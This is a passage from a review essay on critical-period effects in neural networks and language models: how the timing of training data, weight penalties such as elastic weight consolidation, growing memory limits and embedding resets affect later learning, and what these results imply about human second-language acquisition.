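Here *N* is the number of weights and ℓ(*t*) is the error or loss on the target material after *t* training steps. A positive value means the wrong start does harm that no amount of second-phase training repairs. Training can't continue indefinitely, so they stopped when performance on the target had levelled off.

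The first experiments used small image networks with two hidden layers, trained to recognise handwritten characters or items of clothing. The harmful early material was real images with random labels, which the network could only memorise. This phase lasted 30,000 steps, and the second lasted 120,000. Every fourth step of the second phase used a fresh set of randomly labelled images. The learning rate was constant.

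Narrow networks trained first on random labels ended up much worse at the real task than narrow networks trained first on the real task. The gap shrank sharply as the networks got wider and almost disappeared in the widest ones. The narrow networks had enough capacity for the real task, since they learned it well when it came first. The early training on random labels hurt their performance even though they had forgotten most of those labels by the end.

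To look for a cause, Harwani and Zheng compared the units that responded most strongly after the random-label phase with those that responded most strongly to the real task at the end. The two groups generally overlapped less in wider networks. Perhaps a wide network can leave its old units unchanged and use others, while a narrow one has to repurpose units already in use. Harwani and Zheng did not intervene on the units to test this.

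These results support the capacity explanation for Ellis and Lambon Ralph's small simulations, which also used arbitrary patterns. But spare capacity doesn't remove every effect of early training, since warm-starting still harmed the wider and deeper networks that Berariu and colleagues tested.

Harwani and Zheng then trained language models with about 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion weights. The first half of training used either English or another kind of text (code, mathematics, German or Finnish). In the second half, three-quarters of the steps used English and the rest used the other kind. At all three sizes, models that started with the other kind had a higher final loss on English. The learning rate was constant after a brief warm-up, so a falling learning rate can't explain the difference.

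The amount of English might explain it, though. The models that started with English spent 87.5% of their steps on it (all of the first half and three-quarters of the second), compared with 37.5% for the others. Harwani and Zheng observed that each half was largely long enough for performance to level off, which would make the imbalance less important. But the runs were short. The models read text one byte (roughly one English letter) at a time, and the largest had about 1.4 bytes of training text per weight. Engineers often aim for around 20 tokens per weight, and a token usually covers several letters. A model trained on so little text would probably benefit from more English whenever it came.

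These experiments don't show what happens when only the model grows, either. Harwani and Zheng gave larger models more text to keep them short of capacity for their task. But text per weight still fell by about half, from 2.9 bytes in the smallest model to 1.4 in the largest, so capacity relative to the task was not constant. Testing the capacity explanation would require training models of several sizes on the same text, with 37.5% English either mixed in from the start or held back until the second half.

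The proposed remedy, "exposure therapy", has the same problem. It gives each training step a 30% chance of switching to English from a small set that reappears later. This lowered the English loss at every model size, but it also raised the share of English from 37.5% to about 56% of all steps. The combined loss on English and the other material improved too, but that test weighted the two equally, so a more even split of training could have improved it without any change in plasticity.

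In one variation, Harwani and Zheng removed the competing practice by training 100-million-weight models first on English and then only on the new material. Exposure therapy made little difference to the final loss on code and mathematics, though it still helped with German and Finnish. Harwani and Zheng suggest that code and mathematics share more structure with English text. If so, the late start mattered less where more of the early learning carried over, as in the reading networks of Zevin and Seidenberg.

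### Starting with abstract data

Early training can also help with material that comes much later. Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, gave small language models a short warm-up that contained no language. Each example was a list of instructions to add symbols to a stack or remove the top one, and the model had to report what was left. For instance, after "add A, add B, remove one, add C", the stack holds A and C.

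The warm-up took around 1% of training. The models then trained on ordinary English web pages. Afterwards, they were fine-tuned (trained further on a narrower task) to answer questions that required several steps, such as finding out who directed a film and then where that person was born.

The warm-up raised the scores of a model with 135 million weights by up to 3.9 points on a scale of 0 to 100 that measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. A model with 360 million weights improved on two of the three question sets and hardly changed on the third. The gains were mostly on questions where each step depends on the previous one. The models were no better at predicting English text, so perplexity would not have shown the benefit.

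To test timing, Shinnick and colleagues inserted the stack phase at the start of language training, after 25%, 50% or 75% of it, or at the end. The amounts of stack and language training were the same each time. Language training paused for the stack phase and then resumed its own learning-rate schedule, so a late stack phase did not take smaller steps just because that schedule had decayed. The phase helped most at the start and less in the middle, the opposite of what a recency effect would produce. At the end it gave no average benefit, even at the best of several learning rates.

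This is the cleanest evidence of a critical-period effect in these larger text experiments, and the effect lasted. Shinnick and colleagues saved copies of the model at successive points during 2.7 billion tokens of language training, then fine-tuned them. The copies that had started with the stack task did better at every point.

Several thousand steps without any language could have damaged what the older model already knew, so the result does not show that it had lost the ability to learn about stacks. In a smaller experiment, a model given the stack phase after language training was less accurate at following long chains of links than a model that never had the phase. A phase at the start cannot cause this damage because the model has not yet learned any English, and a phase in the middle leaves time for later training to repair it. Inserting an equally long but useless phase at each point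 would show how much of the timing effect comes from this damage.

The content of the early phase also mattered. In one control, the model followed the same instructions for a queue, where the oldest symbol leaves first. Models given this warm-up were worse at answering questions than models given none, although their loss on English was similar. In another control, Shinnick and colleagues shuffled the stack-trained weights within each part of the network. This preserved the weights' sizes but removed most of the benefit, so the benefit did not come only from a better scale for the starting weights.

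### Which text matters at which stage

Models may also benefit from different kinds of ordinary text at different times. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, looked for such changes in 18 existing training runs, with models ranging from 70 million to 12 billion weights. They asked how far each batch of text moved a model towards the weights it would eventually have:

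contribution = ‖θ\* − θ<sub>*t*</sub>‖² − ‖θ\* − θ<sub>*t*+1</sub>‖²

where θ<sub>*t*</sub> stands for the weights before the step, θ<sub>*t*+1</sub> for the weights after it, and θ\* for the final weights. A positive score means that the step brought the model closer to its destination. They estimated the contributions of individual passages from checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training.

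Among the passages with large contributions, those about literature were relatively more prominent early in training, and those about science and computing became more prominent later. This shift appeared at most model sizes and with different random starting weights. Nishida and colleagues point out that some recent training recipes already move mathematics and code towards the end.

The study describes which text moved these models toward their final weights, θ\*, at each stage of training, but it did not reschedule any text, so it can't show that literature has to come early. The final weights also depend on the order in which the model saw its data, and a different order would have led to different weights. The rankings changed markedly when the researchers used a much earlier checkpoint as θ\* instead of the last one. When they measured influence by the effect on prediction of particular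 kinds of text, the shift from literature to science did not consistently appear.

### Reasoning data before or after pretraining

Many developers add most of their reasoning examples, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems, after pretraining. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) tested whether that is too late. They pretrained four models, each with 8 billion weights, on a trillion tokens per model. Reasoning examples made up a fifth of the tokens for three of the models, while the fourth, a baseline, got none. They then fine-tuned all four on reasoning examples.

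After fine-tuning, the baseline averaged 26.6% on tests of mathematics, science, coding and following instructions, while the other models averaged between 37.3% and 51.0%. After a further stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, the baseline reached 37.9% and the best of the other models reached 56.7%. Akter and colleagues conclude that pretraining lays foundations that fine-tuning can't fully replace.

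However, the models given reasoning data early were trained on about 200 billion tokens of it in pretraining and then received the same fine-tuning as the baseline. Akter and colleagues tried doubling the baseline's fine-tuning data. This raised its score to 34.0% and closed about 70% of its gap to the weakest of the other three models, but left it far behind the best. Step sizes also differed, because the learning rate in fine-tuning was 0.000005, 60 times lower than its pretraining peak of 0.0003. The experiment gives developers a good reason to include reasoning data early, but starting late was only one of the baseline's several disadvantages.

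*Physics of Language Models* (2026) also warns about adding skills late. A model pretrained only on error-free solutions does not learn to correct its own mistakes in a short round of fine-tuning. Training all the weights also fails, unless it lasts about as long as pretraining did. That exception is evidence against a critical period that has ended, since the ordinary fine-tuning stage may just be too short to teach the skill. *Physics of Language Models* recommends mixing reasoning examples into pretraining from an early stage, and this advice holds under either explanation.

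Very long pretraining could also make a model harder to teach. The closest evidence comes from Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, whose models learned Vietnamese more slowly after very long training on other languages. Their formula puts the turning point for a model with 8 billion weights at roughly 10 trillion tokens, ten times as much training as Akter and colleagues gave theirs. This estimate extrapolates to a model about 25 times the size of the largest one tested, and learning Vietnamese is not the same as learning to reason. Still, the estimate gives no reason to think that a general loss of plasticity held the baseline back.

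### When to introduce safety data

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied when safety material was added to the training data. Their models had 1.7 billion weights and trained on 600 billion tokens. The safety material included harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger and examples of refusing harmful requests. In some runs it also included harmful passages marked with a warning tag. The researchers introduced this material at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. Until they introduced it, the models trained only on text already rated safe.

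The best time to introduce the safety material depended on how the model produced its answers. With ordinary sampling, where the model picks each token from the few most likely options, models that started the safety material after 20% or 60% of training complied with fewer harmful requests than those that had it from the beginning. Models that never had it were the least safe before any fine-tuning. Another method, SafeBeam, develops several answers at once and drops those in which the warning tag seems likely to come next. It generally worked best when the tags had been there from the start, presumably because the model had more training in linking them to harmful text, but it did better against deliberately engineered attacks when the tags were introduced later.

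Models that started on safety material earlier also saw more of it in total. If it arrived at a steady rate, a model that started after 60% of training saw only 40% as much as one that started at the beginning. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this imbalance but argue that timing must matter too, because more safety material did not consistently make the models safer. However, an intermediate amount of safety material might be best, which would produce the same pattern even if timing had no effect.

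Recency may also contribute, since a model that starts its safety material late has done a larger share of its safety training recently. After the researchers fine-tuned the models on harmless mathematics problems, starting at 20% gave the best results with ordinary sampling. The 60% start may therefore have done well earlier partly because its safety training was more recent, an advantage that the mathematics training then partly erased. The blur experiments with image networks separated these possibilities by moving a deficit of fixed length through training. Researchers could separate them here by moving a fixed-size block of safety material through training and following it with the same amount of ordinary text each time.

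## Adding a maturational change to the network

Most experiments on data order changed only the training text. Researchers have also altered the network during training to imitate a maturing brain. Some made it less plastic once it had learned a first language (L1), and others gave it a short memory that grew as training continued. If an altered network behaves like people, the alteration is enough to produce that behaviour, though people may behave that way for another reason.

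### Protecting the first language's weights

Lowering the learning rate would slow all the weights. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017 to limit catastrophic forgetting, is more selective. When L1 training ends, the training program saves a copy of the weights and estimates each one's Fisher information, or importance for L1. While the model learns the second language (L2), the program then minimises

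L2 loss + λ × Σ *F*<sub>*i*</sub> (θ<sub>*i*</sub> − θ\*<sub>*i*</sub>)²

where θ<sub>*i*</sub> is the current value of weight *i*, θ\*<sub>*i*</sub> its value at the end of L1 training, *F*<sub>*i*</sub> its Fisher information and λ the strength of the penalty. The sum runs over all the weights.

Suppose λ is 20, and one weight mattered a great deal for L1 (*F* = 0.5) while another hardly mattered (*F* = 0.0005). Moving the first by one unit adds 20 × 0.5 = 10 to the penalty, and moving the second by one unit adds 0.01. Suppose also that L2 would be best served by moving each weight by exactly one unit, and that after a move of *d* the remaining L2 loss is ½(1 − *d*)². The total is smallest at

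*d* = 1 / (1 + 2λ*F*)

The unimportant weight therefore moves 98% of the way to its best L2 value, and the important one moves only 5%.

Constantinescu and colleagues used EWC in their fifth training schedule. They started from the same L1-trained models as in the sequential schedule, where L1 text stops when L2 text begins, and applied the penalty throughout L2 training, so plasticity fell in a single step. They set λ to 20 for GPT-2 and 150 for RoBERTa because at those values each model finished about equally good at predicting both languages. The even balance therefore results from their choice of λ and is not evidence about the models. Equal loss on German and English text also may not mean equal proficiency.

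With the penalty, the models kept much more of their L1 than the ordinary sequential models did, but their L2 was much worse. Stronger penalties held L1 at its original level but left the models almost unable to learn L2. Weaker penalties harmed L2 less, but the models lost their L1, by amounts that varied more from run to run. Keeping L1 at the level of a monolingual model raised L2 loss by roughly 1.5 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural). That increase multiplies perplexity by *e*<sup>1.5</sup>, or about 4.5.

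When Constantinescu and colleagues extended training from 6 to 48 epochs per language, the final L2 scores under EWC hardly improved. The worked example shows why, since the important weight comes to rest 5% of the way to its L2 optimum, leaving 91% of its L2 loss in place, and further training can only bring it closer to that resting point. A lower learning rate, by contrast, would have slowed the weight without changing the value it was moving toward. The curve that Hartshorne and colleagues fitted to human learners is closer to a lowered learning rate, because in their model age slows learning but the target remains full mastery.

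### Whether the penalty explains anything

Constantinescu and colleagues built in the L1 retention, since a penalty for moving away from the L1 weights will obviously protect L1. The damage to L2 was less predictable. Kirkpatrick and colleagues designed EWC so that a network could learn a new task using the weights that the old task didn't need, and the interleaved models had already shown that GPT-2 has the capacity for both languages. A model with the penalty might therefore have learned both well. The trade-off suggests that the two languages rely on many of the same weights, or that a single importance score per weight is too crude, since it ignores how weights work in combination.

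In the experiment with many first languages, an L1 more closely related to English seemed to improve English grammar scores only under EWC, an effect that nobody had tuned the penalty to produce. Constantinescu and colleagues infer that models are normally plastic enough to learn a new language's grammar from any starting point, and that the starting point matters only when something limits how much the weights can change. They point out that Isabel Papadimitriou and Dan Jurafsky, who reported in 2020 that a related L1 helps, froze most of their model's weights before introducing L2.

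It is harder to say what kind of account of human learning this supports. Constantinescu and colleagues describe the penalty as akin to an innate loss of plasticity, and the researchers do set its timing from outside. But L1 experience determines which weights it protects, much like entrenchment. A purely maturational loss would affect everything a person tried to learn after a certain age, including a first language learned late. EWC keeps the network close to what it learned before the penalty began, so its effect on a late first language would depend on that earlier learning. The method therefore combines the timing of a maturational account with a mechanism that depends on experience, and its success doesn't favour either account alone.

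Constantinescu and colleagues show that one change can produce both the weaker L2 and the better-preserved L1, as many accounts of the critical period assume. They call this pattern broadly human-like, but they did not compare the models' grammar with that of human late learners, and they do not offer EWC as a theory of what happens in the brain. They also did not vary the age at which the penalty begins while holding L2 practice constant, so there is no age curve to compare with the human one.

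### Less is more

Maturation could also affect learning through the growth of memory, as Elissa Newport proposed in 1990 in her "less is more" hypothesis. On her account, a child who remembers only a few words at a time finds the basic patterns in them, while an adult takes in more, which makes those patterns harder to find.

A short memory simplifies the problem by reducing the number of word pairs the learner has to consider. A 12-word sentence contains 66 pairs of words that might be grammatically connected, but a learner that can look back only two words has just 21 to consider. Most connections in ordinary sentences are between words that are close together, but the learner misses every long-distance connection until its memory grows.

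Elman (1993) provided the best-known support for this idea in *Learning and development in neural networks*. He trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial language with singular and plural nouns, verbs that did or didn't take objects, and relative clauses, as in "boys who chase dogs see girls". The network failed when it was trained on the full language from the start. It sometimes matched a verb correctly to a subject many words earlier, then got the agreement wrong between two neighbouring words. Changing the starting weights, the architecture and the training settings did not help.

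The network succeeded when Elman gave it simple sentences first. He trained it in five phases, raising the share of sentences with relative clauses from none to all. But children hear complicated sentences from birth, so he also tried using the full range of sentences throughout and changing the network's memory instead. In the first phase, after every three or four words, he wiped the feedback that carried information about earlier words. He lengthened the interval to four or five words, then five or six, then six or seven, and in the last phase he stopped wiping the feedback. The first phase took 12 epochs, compared with 5 when the sentences themselves were simple, because much of what the network received was useless to it. After that it learned quickly, and it ended up performing as well as the network that had started with simple sentences.

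Elman argued that the short window filters the input, because only simple sentences and fragments fit inside it. The network learns from these to distinguish nouns from verbs and singular from plural. Those distinctions then restrict what it can learn next, and they happen to be the right ones to build on. In his account, early commitment makes it possible to learn a first language, even though the same process supposedly impairs learning an L2 late.

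He also described a case in which starting small can prevent a network from learning a task. The network has to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. If the example in which both inputs are 1 is left out at first, the simpler rule "output 1 if either input is 1" fits all the other examples. The network learns that rule and typically can't unlearn it when the missing example is added. Early limits therefore help only if learning the simple part of a task brings the network closer to the right solution for the rest.

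### Trouble reproducing the benefit

Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, tried to repeat the simulations that started with simple sentences, but could not find the benefit. Their language had almost the same grammar, but in most versions they added rules of meaning. For instance, anyone could walk, but only a human could walk something else, and it had to be a dog. They compared networks that started with simple sentences to networks trained throughout on a corpus in which 75% of the sentences were complex, and trained both groups for 26 epochs.

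The networks that got the complex corpus from the start learned it well. Starting with simple sentences did not give a better result in any of the six versions of the language, and overall it gave a worse one. The disadvantage grew when the words in a relative clause had to make sense with the noun they described, as they do in English. A clause like "who bark" then gives a clue that the noun is "dogs", which a network can use to connect the noun to the verb that follows the clause.

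Rohde and Plaut then copied Elman's training settings as closely as they could, including his much smaller starting weights and a different measure of error. The networks' final error was about 20 times as large as with Rohde and Plaut's own settings, and starting with simple sentences still produced a higher error than starting with the full language (0.107 against 0.088). So the settings mattered much more than the order of the sentences, and unsuitable settings may be why Elman's network failed on the full language. Rohde and Plaut did find one artificial case in which starting small helped. Every sentence in the final corpus contained a relative clause, and nothing in these clauses depended on the rest of the sentence, not even whether a verb was singular or plural.

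Rohde and Plaut explain that recurrent networks find short-range patterns first without any help, then use them to learn longer ones. Restricting the input does not help with this, and it can let a network settle into a scheme that it later has to rebuild. The 1997 experiments did not limit memory, but those in the longer article that followed, *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* (Rohde and Plaut, 1999), did. They report that neither simplified input nor limited memory was necessary, and that both hindered learning as the language became more like English. They suggest that children may not need maturational limits to learn grammar.

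### Growing memory in a small language model

The idea has since returned in a modern kind of network. Mita, Yoshida and Oseki (2025), in *Developmentally-plausible Working Memory Shapes a Critical Period for Language Acquisition*, limited the memory of a small version of GPT-2 and relaxed the limit during training. GPT-2 is a transformer, which uses earlier words through a process called attention. It scores each earlier word for relevance and converts the scores into shares of influence. Mita and colleagues subtracted a penalty from each score, equal to a slope *m* times the word's distance, and reduced the slope after every epoch:

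*m*<sub>*t*</sub> = *m*<sub>0</sub> × *r*<sup>*t*</sup>

Here *t* is the epoch and *r* was 0.6. Subtracting *m* × distance from a score multiplies the word's relative share by *e*<sup>−*m* × distance</sup>. If the slope *m* starts at 1, a word ten places back gets about 0.00005 of the share it would otherwise have. Nine epochs later the slope is about 0.01, and the same word keeps 90% of that share. They chose this curve because human working memory grows quickly in early childhood and levels off after about age 15.

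The researchers trained the models on either 5 million words of speech addressed to children aged 1 to 6 or half a million sentences from Wikipedia. They then tested them on minimal pairs covering 13 areas of grammar, where guessing scores 50%. Besides the main model, they trained an ordinary GPT-2 with no memory limit, a model with a fixed limit, one whose memory grew linearly, and one whose memory shrank, following the main model's curve in reverse.

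| Memory during training | Score after speech to children | Score after Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 56.5% | 54.7% |
| Fixed limit | 56.8% | 54.7% |
| Growing in a straight line | 61.6% | 58.6% |
| Growing quickly, then levelling off | 62.2% | 59.1% |
| Shrinking | 56.5% | 52.9% |

The shrinking memory is the most useful comparison because it exposed the model to the same range of limits, so the benefit can't come simply from varying them. The direction of change seems to matter, and the similar results on Wikipedia show that the benefit doesn't depend on the way adults talk to children. However, the two models finished training with very different memory limits, and their test scores may partly reflect that difference.

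The effect of growing memory varied widely between areas of grammar. Among the models trained on speech to children, it raised accuracy on pronoun case (*he* or *him*) from 70.8% to 95.2%, and on words like *any* and *ever*, which are acceptable only in certain contexts, from 53.9% to 85.0%. But on sentences that leave out a repeated word, accuracy fell from 73.3% to 43.1%, which is worse than guessing. Four of the 13 areas account for the whole improvement in the average. On the other nine, the model with growing memory averaged about 3 points lower than the one with no limit. None of the models did better than chance on subject-verb agreement, which Elman's network had learned.

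The effect of growing memory also depended on sentence length, which Mita and colleagues tested by training models on sets of Wikipedia sentences of different lengths. For sentences of 5 to 10 words, growing memory made no real difference (46.8%, against 47.2% without a limit). For 11 to 50 words, it raised the score from 47.0% to 58.7%. This difference fits the idea of a filter, because a short sentence leaves little to filter out. For longer sentences, the gains were between 2 and 4 points, but every score was well below chance, so these gains are weak evidence about grammar.

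This conflicts with Rohde and Plaut's finding, possibly because the networks differ. A recurrent network has trouble carrying information across many words, so it learns short-range patterns first even without an imposed limit. A transformer can use every word in its input equally easily from the start of training. Imposing a limit may give it the preference for nearby words that the recurrent network already had.

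### From a better start to a worse late learner

Mita and colleagues refer to a critical period in their paper's title, but they studied only one language and always introduced it at the first step of training. The growing memory helped the network learn that language, but it does not follow that the network would learn a language introduced later less well.

The experiment can be read as a comparison of ages. Mita and colleagues describe the model with no memory limit as having the mature memory of a person past adolescence, so it stands for an adult learning a first language, while the model with growing memory stands for a child. On this reading, the child does better, as expected. But no real adult matches the model with no limit, because even someone who encounters their first language late has years of other experience, and the network had none. People who learn a second language late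 also have a first language, which could help or hinder them regardless of how mature their memory is.

A direct test would start L2 at several points while the memory is still growing and after it stops, with the same amount of L2 practice each time. Networks with a fixed memory and the same schedules would serve as controls. If late starters did worse only in the networks with growing memory, maturation would explain the difference. Monner and colleagues came closest to this test, with much smaller networks that learned grammatical gender.

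### A memory limit that never changes

Adults, like children, forget the exact words of a sentence soon after hearing them. Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, tested whether this permanent limit helps a transformer learn. They reduced the influence of each earlier word according to its distance from the current word, using the same rule throughout training. For each comparison, they trained ten pairs of models. The models in each pair started with the same weights and received the same text in the same order, so they differed only in memory.

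When the fading began immediately, the models became slightly worse at predicting text. They also made spelling mistakes, because GPT-2 often splits a word into several tokens and the fading disrupted the links between them. Thamma and Heilbron then added a buffer that kept the most recent 5 to 10 tokens (about 3 to 7 words) intact, based on people's brief sensory memory for sounds. With the buffer, fading memory raised the average score on the BLiMP grammar test by 1.0 percentage points after training on 10 million words and by 2.3 points after 100 million. It also improved prediction consistently, though only by about as much as prediction varies between runs with different random starting weights. Scores did not fall significantly in any area of grammar.

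Thamma and Heilbron think fading memory most likely helps because it builds in the assumption that nearby words usually matter most, which the model would otherwise have to learn from data. They expect the advantage to shrink with the much larger amounts of text used to train commercial models. If they are right, a limited memory can help a learner even if it never grows. That weakens the link between "less is more" and age, because a limit that children and adults share can't explain why children do better.

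The fixed limit that Mita and colleagues tested brought almost no benefit, so the form of the limit seems to matter. Their limit used different slopes for different parts of the attention mechanism and had no protected buffer. Thamma and Heilbron suggest combining the two approaches, starting with a severe limit and relaxing it to a normal human one instead of to perfect memory.

Researchers often use language models to predict how long people will take to read each word, on the principle that readers slow down at words they don't expect. Although fading memory is more like human memory, the models that had it made worse predictions than those with perfect memory, on two collections of reading times and with both amounts of training text.

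### Resetting part of the network

Engineers usually want a model that can learn a new language at any time, the opposite of a critical period. Yihong Chen and colleagues proposed a way to encourage this in *Improving Language Plasticity via Pretraining with Active Forgetting* (2023). The first layer of a language model is a table that gives each token in the vocabulary its own list of numbers. While pretraining a RoBERTa model on English, the researchers repeatedly reset this table to random values without resetting the other layers. The other layers had to work with each newly learned table, so they could not come to depend on the details of any one.

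Chen and colleagues then added a language by freezing the upper layers and training a new table on text in that language. Models that had gone through the resets adapted faster than ordinary ones. They also did better when there was little text in the new language, particularly if the language was distant from English.

This method uses resets to stop one layer from settling, whereas EWC ties the weights to what they learned from L1. Dohare and colleagues used a similar remedy in image networks. Neither remedy shows that the original network had an onset effect. Chen and colleagues did not compare early and late starts in a language, and by freezing the upper layers they removed most of the plasticity that an ordinary late learner would have had. The method's advantage with scarce text resembles the finding in matrix-completion networks, where the harm from earlier training also depended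 on scarce data. A comparison of early and late starts, with and without resets and with different amounts of L2 text, would show whether the resets repair a disadvantage of starting late or just make it easier to fit a new vocabulary to a frozen model.

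## What network results can show about human learners

Researchers agree that a penalty, a reset or a growing memory can change how well a network learns late, but they dispute what such networks show about people. People show critical-period effects too, but researchers cannot directly inspect or change their learning rule.

### What a counterexample refutes

One counterexample is enough to refute the strong innate claim, that critical-period effects require innate constraints, or the strong experiential claim, that successful learning always produces these effects. But a counterexample doesn't identify the cause in people, because different causes can produce the same scores. A network that learns German first learns English badly if its learning rate has decayed on a schedule, or if a penalty keeps its weights close to those it learned for German. These two causes can't be distinguished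 from the English scores alone.

Whether network results refute the strong innate claim depends on which effects it covers. If it covers every critical-period effect, the image networks refute it, since early blur harmed them even at a constant learning rate. But its defenders usually have grammar in mind. Constantinescu and colleagues think transformers are general enough to provide a counterexample there, because the same design also works for images and protein structures, but their transformers showed no critical-period effect. Monner and colleagues trained small networks on Spanish and French gender, and even those of fixed size learned L2 less well after a longer delay. This is a counterexample, but a limited one, because gender is a small part of grammar and the networks were tiny.

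The case against the strong experiential claim depends on what counts as "successful". The GPT-2 models scored well below people on the grammar test, so a defender of the claim can keep asking for a better learner. The claim is testable only if researchers set the score at which the effect should appear before they run the experiment. Human native speakers aren't a uniform standard either, since, as Caldwell-Harris and MacWhinney point out, they differ in how well they command their L1.

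"The same effect" is harder to define. Late human learners typically fall short of native speakers even after decades of practice, keep their first language, differ widely from one another, and have more trouble with accent than with vocabulary. If any lasting trace of early experience counts as a critical-period effect, very many networks show one, which makes the strong innate claim easy to refute and the strong experiential claim hard to refute. If only the full human pattern counts, no network has shown it, and the experiential claim becomes the easy one to refute. A fair test therefore has to use the same definition for both claims. Much of the disagreement over the speech networks comes from the choice of definition, since one team looked for a late-learning disadvantage and the other for traces of a lost language.

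Comparing networks internally might show whether similar scores reflect similar learning. In *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training*, Benymon, Whipps and Ghobadi (2026) compared the internal activity of models in L2 training with that of an English-only model, using 20 sentences per language. Similarity for the L2 increased in both transformer layers they examined, and German and Finnish differed more in the second of these layers than in the first. The result is preliminary because each condition had only one training run, and there is no human measurement to compare it with yet.

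### Which explanation to assume first

Since a counterexample can't settle the human case, both sides have argued about what to believe in the meantime.

Constantinescu and colleagues appeal to "a sort of Copernican Principle": without evidence to the contrary, we should assume that neither people nor language models are unusual among possible language learners. Ordinary learning didn't produce critical-period effects in their models, so by this principle we should provisionally assume that it doesn't produce them in people. Anyone who thinks it does should identify the difference between people and models that is responsible.

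A rule that Laplace devised for predicting from small samples gives an idea of how much this is worth. If nobody knows how common a property is, and *s* of *n* randomly chosen cases have it, the chance that the next case has it is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Before any experiment, the chance that ordinary learning produces an onset effect in the next learner is 1/2. If GPT-2 and RoBERTa count as two independent cases without the effect, the chance falls to 1/4. But they are both transformers trained on the same text, so they are closer to one case, and counting them as one gives 1/3. Adding Monner and colleagues' networks as one case with the effect brings the chance back to 1/2. Researchers also choose learners that engineers have already made to work well, rather than choosing at random.

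People show critical-period effects and these models don't, so the two already differ in some way that matters. The difference could be a biological timetable, but it could equally be how people learn or what happens to them as they grow up. We can't tell which by assuming that people are typical.

Plantinga and colleagues start from the opposite default. Every learner has experience, and experience alone can produce critical-period effects, so they treat it as the null hypothesis, the explanation that stands until evidence overturns it. Anyone proposing a maturational cause must then show that the effect is larger than learning alone would produce. The researchers don't rule out a role for biology, but they argue that lasting traces of a lost language are no longer evidence by themselves for a maturational window, because a network whose plasticity never followed a maturational schedule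 also kept such traces.

This null hypothesis is a reasonable default for those traces. It is much weaker for late L2 learning, because the networks learned the second language just as well after the switch. A null hypothesis should also include an expected effect size, and no network yet predicts how much worse a person's grammar will be if they start English at 20 instead of 5. Until one does, there is no definite figure for a maturational account to exceed. The default should probably be chosen separately for each effect, and neither account has enough support to be the default for the onset effect.

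### Differences between networks and people

Several differences could make a network a poor guide, and they don't all point the same way.

Forgetting may be the most important difference between networks and people. A network that switches completely to English soon loses its German, so it learns most of its English with little competition from German, whereas an adult emigrant learns English with a working L1 in place. Caldwell-Harris and MacWhinney suggest that older children keep their L1 partly because its words and patterns have become so interconnected, helped by literacy, that they can replay it in their heads without hearing it. The networks' forgetting could hide an onset effect that occurs in people. Schedules that kept L1 in training are therefore the better comparison, but the two text models gave conflicting results on whether continued L1 practice helped or hurt.

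Spare capacity could also hide an effect, as the small simulations suggest, but nobody knows how to measure the capacity a brain has left for a second language. The amount of data makes comparison with people just as difficult. The text models received far more L1 than a person hears, which should strengthen entrenchment, but they also received a great deal of L2, which should help correct it. Adults who learn from a few hours of classes a week are more like the matrix-completion networks that had too few entries to undo what they had learned first.

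People also have experience of the world that both languages describe. Someone who knows what a train is can attach a German word to it at once. Constantinescu and colleagues mention this shared non-linguistic experience as something text models lack. It apparently makes the vocabulary of a late L2 easier to learn, since young adults learn new words much faster than children. But it may hinder grammar learning, because a learner who can follow a conversation by matching key words to known meanings has less need to notice word endings.

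Human bilinguals seem to keep their languages partly separate in the brain, while these models use all their weights for both. Separation might protect the first language and reduce interference with the second, so a network without it could look worse than a person. Of the differences between networks and people, researchers fully control only the learning rate, and they have no way to decide which setting corresponds to an adult brain.

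### What changes with age besides the brain

Caldwell-Harris and MacWhinney trace much of the human age effect to the learner's situation as well as to the learner. They call age an "organizing variable" because it leads to changes in schooling, friendships, motives and opportunities that affect how much of a language a person takes in.

In Caldwell-Harris and MacWhinney's account, a learner's two languages compete to express the same meaning, and the more practised one tends to win. An English speaker who wants to say "I often go" in French may produce *je souvent vais*, in the English order, instead of *je vais souvent*. Such errors get harder to avoid as the first language becomes entrenched. Adults also tend to take phrases apart too soon, which Caldwell-Harris and MacWhinney call overanalysis. From *mit der Bahn* ("by train"), they may learn only that *Bahn* means railway, and miss what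 *der* shows about the noun's gender and case. A child is more likely to store the whole phrase and find the pattern in it later.

Age differences in language learning also have social causes. In a study of young immigrants from China to the United States, those aged 5 to 9 hardly used Chinese with other children, because few children at their school spoke it. The two oldest, aged 15 and 16, sought out Chinese-speaking friends, sometimes from distant neighbourhoods. The teenagers therefore heard less English, partly because they were more able to arrange their own lives. Small children also get patient help and quick rewards for their first attempts at a language, while adults more often get corrections. An adult with a job and a family also has reason to rely on the language they already know.

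Research on Italian immigrants to Canada shows how hard it is to separate these influences from age. Those who arrived before about 15 usually went to English-speaking schools and made English-speaking friends. Men who arrived later mostly worked with other Italians, and many women who arrived later learned English at home from male relatives with Italian accents. Estimates of how much English the immigrants had heard explained differences in their accents just as well as age of arrival did.

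No current network experiment simulates most of this. A network trains on whatever text it receives. It doesn't choose its friends or decide that its English is good enough. Researchers could give late starters less L2 text, and text full of L1 errors, but it would be little surprise if those networks did worse. The controlled experiments equalise practice, which removes one of the main causes that Caldwell-Harris and MacWhinney propose. If they are right, a network with equal practice should show a much smaller onset effect than people do, and perhaps none. The flat results from text models are therefore as compatible with a social explanation as with an innate one.

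The weakness of their account is that it has enough parts, including risks, protections, motives and six levels of language, to fit almost any result after the fact. They acknowledge that they can't yet offer a full mechanism. They also accept some biological limits, most clearly for accent, since many of the nerve cells that control speech movements connect directly to the spinal cord and can't be rewired. They attribute entrenchment partly to myelination and the pruning of connections, so even that isn't purely a result of experience.

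### People who learn their first language late

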